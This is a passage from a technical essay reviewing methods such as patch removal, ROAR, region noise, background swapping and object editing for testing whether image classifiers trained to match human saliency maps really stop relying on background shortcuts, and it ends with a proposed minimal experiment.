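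A vision transformer allows a cleaner way to hide a region, because it can leave out patches. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer tested this way kept its original answers much longer, and that its new answers were usually related to the old ones. Its own LIME ranking now beat the others. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, since transformers generally tolerate hidden regions better. The missing patches also trace the object's outline in coarse blocks, which may still give the network a hint.

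For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues removed half of the patches at random during training. The resulting ResNet's predictions changed less readily when patches were removed, and the test could then separate good rankings from bad ones. An alignment study would need to give every network this extra training, because otherwise the random masks might weaken a shortcut in one network and not in the others.

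Even clean removal needs a baseline for how often models report objects that aren't there. *SpurLens* (2025) dropped an object's patches before vision-language models processed the picture. The models sometimes still reported the object, and did so more often when its usual surroundings remained, which looks like reliance on a shortcut. Some also reported objects in a completely black picture, so part of the error has nothing to do with the surroundings.

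### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deal with unfamiliar pictures by training new networks on them. For each saliency method, they replace the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test pictures with the average colour, then train five networks from scratch and measure how far accuracy falls. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

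A test with random pixels shows why they consider retraining necessary. Replacing 90% of the pixels lowered the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in this form.

Retraining removes the effect of unfamiliar pictures, but the result then measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If we hide the bird in every Waterbirds picture and retrain, the new network can still get about 95% right on pictures of the same mix by using the water, whether the original network relied on the bird, the water or both. When a human map sets the order in which pixels are removed, the original network does not affect the result, because its map is not used and it is not the network being tested. When each network's own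 map sets the order, networks A and B still get the same score, because their maps are identical.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very likely informed the original too. They also made artificial data to show that skipping the retraining can mislead. Each example has 16 features:

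$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector *a* are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features depend on *z*. A much larger random disturbance, η, affects all 16, and ε adds a little noise. Removing the other twelve features first quickly lowered the original linear model's accuracy, but retrained models lost none. Hooker and colleagues count the original model's drop in accuracy as an error because those twelve features contain no information about the label.

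The first result, though, is the right one for a question about strategy. The twelve features reveal the disturbance η, which a linear model can then subtract from the four useful features, so the original model did rely on the twelve. Retraining shows only that a model can work without them.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Human click maps are blurry, so a network trained to match them might improve its ROAR score only because its own maps become blurrier.

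### Noise on the object or its surroundings

Adding noise to a region disrupts a picture less than blacking it out. The test requires masks that separate the object from everything else. Singla and Feizi (2021) produced such masks with little manual work in *Salient ImageNet*. They took a network trained to resist adversarial attacks and selected the five units in its last hidden layer that contributed most to each class. For each unit, they showed crowdworkers the five pictures that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the object itself (a core feature) or to something that often appears with it (a spurious feature). Singla and Feizi then used the unit's activation maps as masks for many more pictures.

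In one striking case, adding noise to any of the spurious features for the class "drake" (a male duck) lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any of the core features lowered it by less than 5%.

The two accuracies are hard to interpret separately, because a network that copes well with noise does well on both. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* corrects for this with relative core sensitivity:

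$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}_{C} - \text{acc}_{S}}{2\min(\bar a,\; 1-\bar a)}$$

Here acc_C is the accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region, acc_S is the accuracy with noise on the core region, and *ā* is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A score of 1 means that noise on the core region lowers accuracy as much as possible relative to noise elsewhere, and 0 means that the location of the noise makes no difference.

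The ordinary ResNet-50 trained on this dataset had an accuracy of 52.0% with noise on the surroundings and 12.1% with noise on the object. With an average accuracy of 32.1%, the largest possible gap is about 64 points, so the actual gap of 40 points gives a score of about 0.62. With a gradient penalty on the non-core regions, both accuracies rose, to 54.4% and 12.4%. The average score over four runs rose only from 0.624 to 0.633, much less than it varied between runs, so the higher accuracy with noise on the surroundings is weak evidence that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on them. Combining the penalty with noise during training raised the score to 0.759, although that training included images similar to the test images.

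The measure can still miss a shortcut, because noise of this strength spoils fine texture but leaves a large stretch of sea looking blue. The masks also depend on which units one particular network learned.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used an earlier version of the measure with hand-drawn object outlines. Equal noise per pixel adds more total noise to a larger region, so they repeated the test with equal totals and got similar results. In ResNets, training against adversarial attacks made the background more important relative to the object. This matters for alignment because, as Singla and Feizi note, such networks tend to have maps that people find easier to interpret. A more readable map can evidently go with greater relative reliance on the background.

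### Swapping backgrounds

Researchers swap backgrounds by cutting out the object and pasting it onto another scene. This can itself confuse a network, so a good test needs a control for it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built one in *Noise or Signal*, using nine broad ImageNet classes such as dogs, fish and vehicles. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class and onto one from a random class. Both versions contain traces of pasting, but only the first has a background that fits the label.

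An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% of those with random backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 20 points with random backgrounds, but it also fell by about 14 points in the same-class control. The 6-point gap between the two is therefore a cleaner measure of how much the network relies on the background. For other ImageNet networks, this gap was as large as 14 points.

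The gap also helps account for general effects of alignment training. If a network only becomes more tolerant of pasted edges, both accuracies rise and the gap can stay the same, but if it relies less on the background, the gap shrinks.

The choice of new background also affects accuracy. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds after removing the original objects. They used the weights of ten trained classifiers to rank the pairings by how different the pasted object's class was from the removed object's class. For example, a television might be far from a forest bird, while another bird would be close. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest.

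A mild swap may therefore miss a shortcut that a stronger swap would reveal. But on some backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human activity, accuracy instead rose with distance, and ranking the classes by their place in a dictionary hierarchy gave a different curve. A fair comparison requires testing every network on the same pairings.

Bersch and colleagues also placed objects on plain black, plain white and noisy backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Which background they used made little difference. But all three look unnatural, so the drop may be due to both the missing context and the strangeness of the images.

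### Removing the object by realistic editing

The reverse test keeps the background and replaces the object with plausible scenery. If an aligned network relies on the gull, its confidence in "waterbird" should fall when only the sea is left. That confidence should fall no more than the ordinary network's if alignment has changed only the map.

We should not expect accuracy to fall to chance when the object is removed. In the experiments by Bersch and colleagues, six representative networks still guessed the missing object's class correctly in 13.3% of the pictures on average, from hundreds of classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) likewise found that the background still contains cues to the label after editing. It enlarged each mask slightly before filling the hole, to avoid leaving traces of the object's edge. Shadows and reflections may remain, so a network could be recognising the gull from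 its reflection rather than using the sea as a shortcut.

In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used a generative model to remove objects one at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited versions. Fourteen people checked whether the object was gone, and the researchers reviewed and excluded failures. They left out objects that covered more than 30% of the picture because the model tended to fill such large holes with too much invented content. This could seriously restrict the method's use on ImageNet, where many photographs show a single large object.

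*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collects real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, instead of editing images. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should assign the object's class a much lower probability on these photographs than on photographs of the object. Such features heavily influenced all the networks trained only on standard ImageNet. Masks or generators can't have caused this result, but the two sets of photographs differ in more than one respect, and someone has to know which feature to look for.

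Where in the network the removal takes place also matters. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) ran a network on a picture and on a copy edited to remove a cue, then copied the responses at the cue's location from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In early layers this largely undid the cue's effect on the answer, but in later layers it often did not, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Hiding a region inside a late layer can therefore leave much of its influence in place, whereas editing the input picture avoids this problem.

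Wang and Lu measure a cue's effect by the change in the logit. A shift common to all logits can distort this measure, so probability or accuracy is safer for comparing aligned networks.

### Comparing errors with people's

The tests so far show whether a network needs a region. Comparing its mistakes with people's may also show something about how it uses that region. If people and a network mistake the same blurred gull for a plane, they may be responding to the same outline.

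*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Error consistency compares which pictures two observers get wrong, and misclassification agreement compares the wrong labels they choose. Raw agreement would be misleading on easy pictures, because two observers who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on right or wrong for 82% of the pictures by chance. Error consistency counts only the agreement beyond chance. If the observers actually agree on 91% of the pictures, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the score is 0.5.

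Xu and colleagues sorted 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lowered people's accuracy, and found that whether convolutional networks or transformers looked more human-like depended on the difficulty of the pictures. The comparison needs pictures of intermediate difficulty, because people make too few errors on undistorted pictures and only guess on the most distorted ones. People also disagree with each other, so their agreement sets a ceiling, and no network came close to it.

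Wen and colleagues compare the effects of removing objects, so their test doesn't depend on errors. They asked people and 19 vision-language models to describe scenes with and without certain objects, and measured which object's removal changed the descriptions most. This object was the same for models and people in 57–65% of the scenes, and the same for two groups of people in 73%. The models gave too much weight to large objects. This is a promising way to compare strategies, although describing a scene is a different task from labeling it.

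Human-like errors are only indirect evidence that a network's strategy has changed. People use backgrounds too, so a network could become more human-like by making the same mistakes about context. A network that handles blur better may also make more human-like errors, whatever maps it was trained on.

### The smallest convincing experiment

A convincing experiment needs three sets of networks: one trained without an alignment loss, one aligned to human maps and one aligned to control maps. The rest of the training should be identical, including weight decay, augmentation and tuning effort. Maps moved onto the background would be a stricter control than shuffled human maps, which often still cover part of the object.

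The researchers would then compute two saliency maps for each network, one with the method used in the loss and one with a different method. If the loss used the input gradient, the second could be an occlusion map, with the occluded regions filled in realistically. If only the first map improves, the training may have changed little else. If both improve, the researchers would still need the removal tests to determine whether the network's strategy changed.

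Those tests should remove the background and the object separately. One test keeps the object and replaces the background with scenes from the same class and from other classes, so that comparing the two cancels out the effect of pasting. The other keeps the background and replaces the object with plausible scenery. Every network gets the same pictures, and people check beforehand that each edit removed all of its target and nothing else. The human maps changed the strategy if the networks trained with them lose less performance than *both* other sets of networks when the background comes from another class, and lose more confidence when the object is gone.

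The differences may be small, so the experiment needs enough pictures and several training runs. Xiao and colleagues' test set has 4,050 pictures, so at 76% accuracy the standard error from the choice of pictures alone is about 0.7 points. A drop in the background gap from 6 points to 5 in a single run would be weak evidence that alignment changed the model's strategy, even if the new maps looked good.
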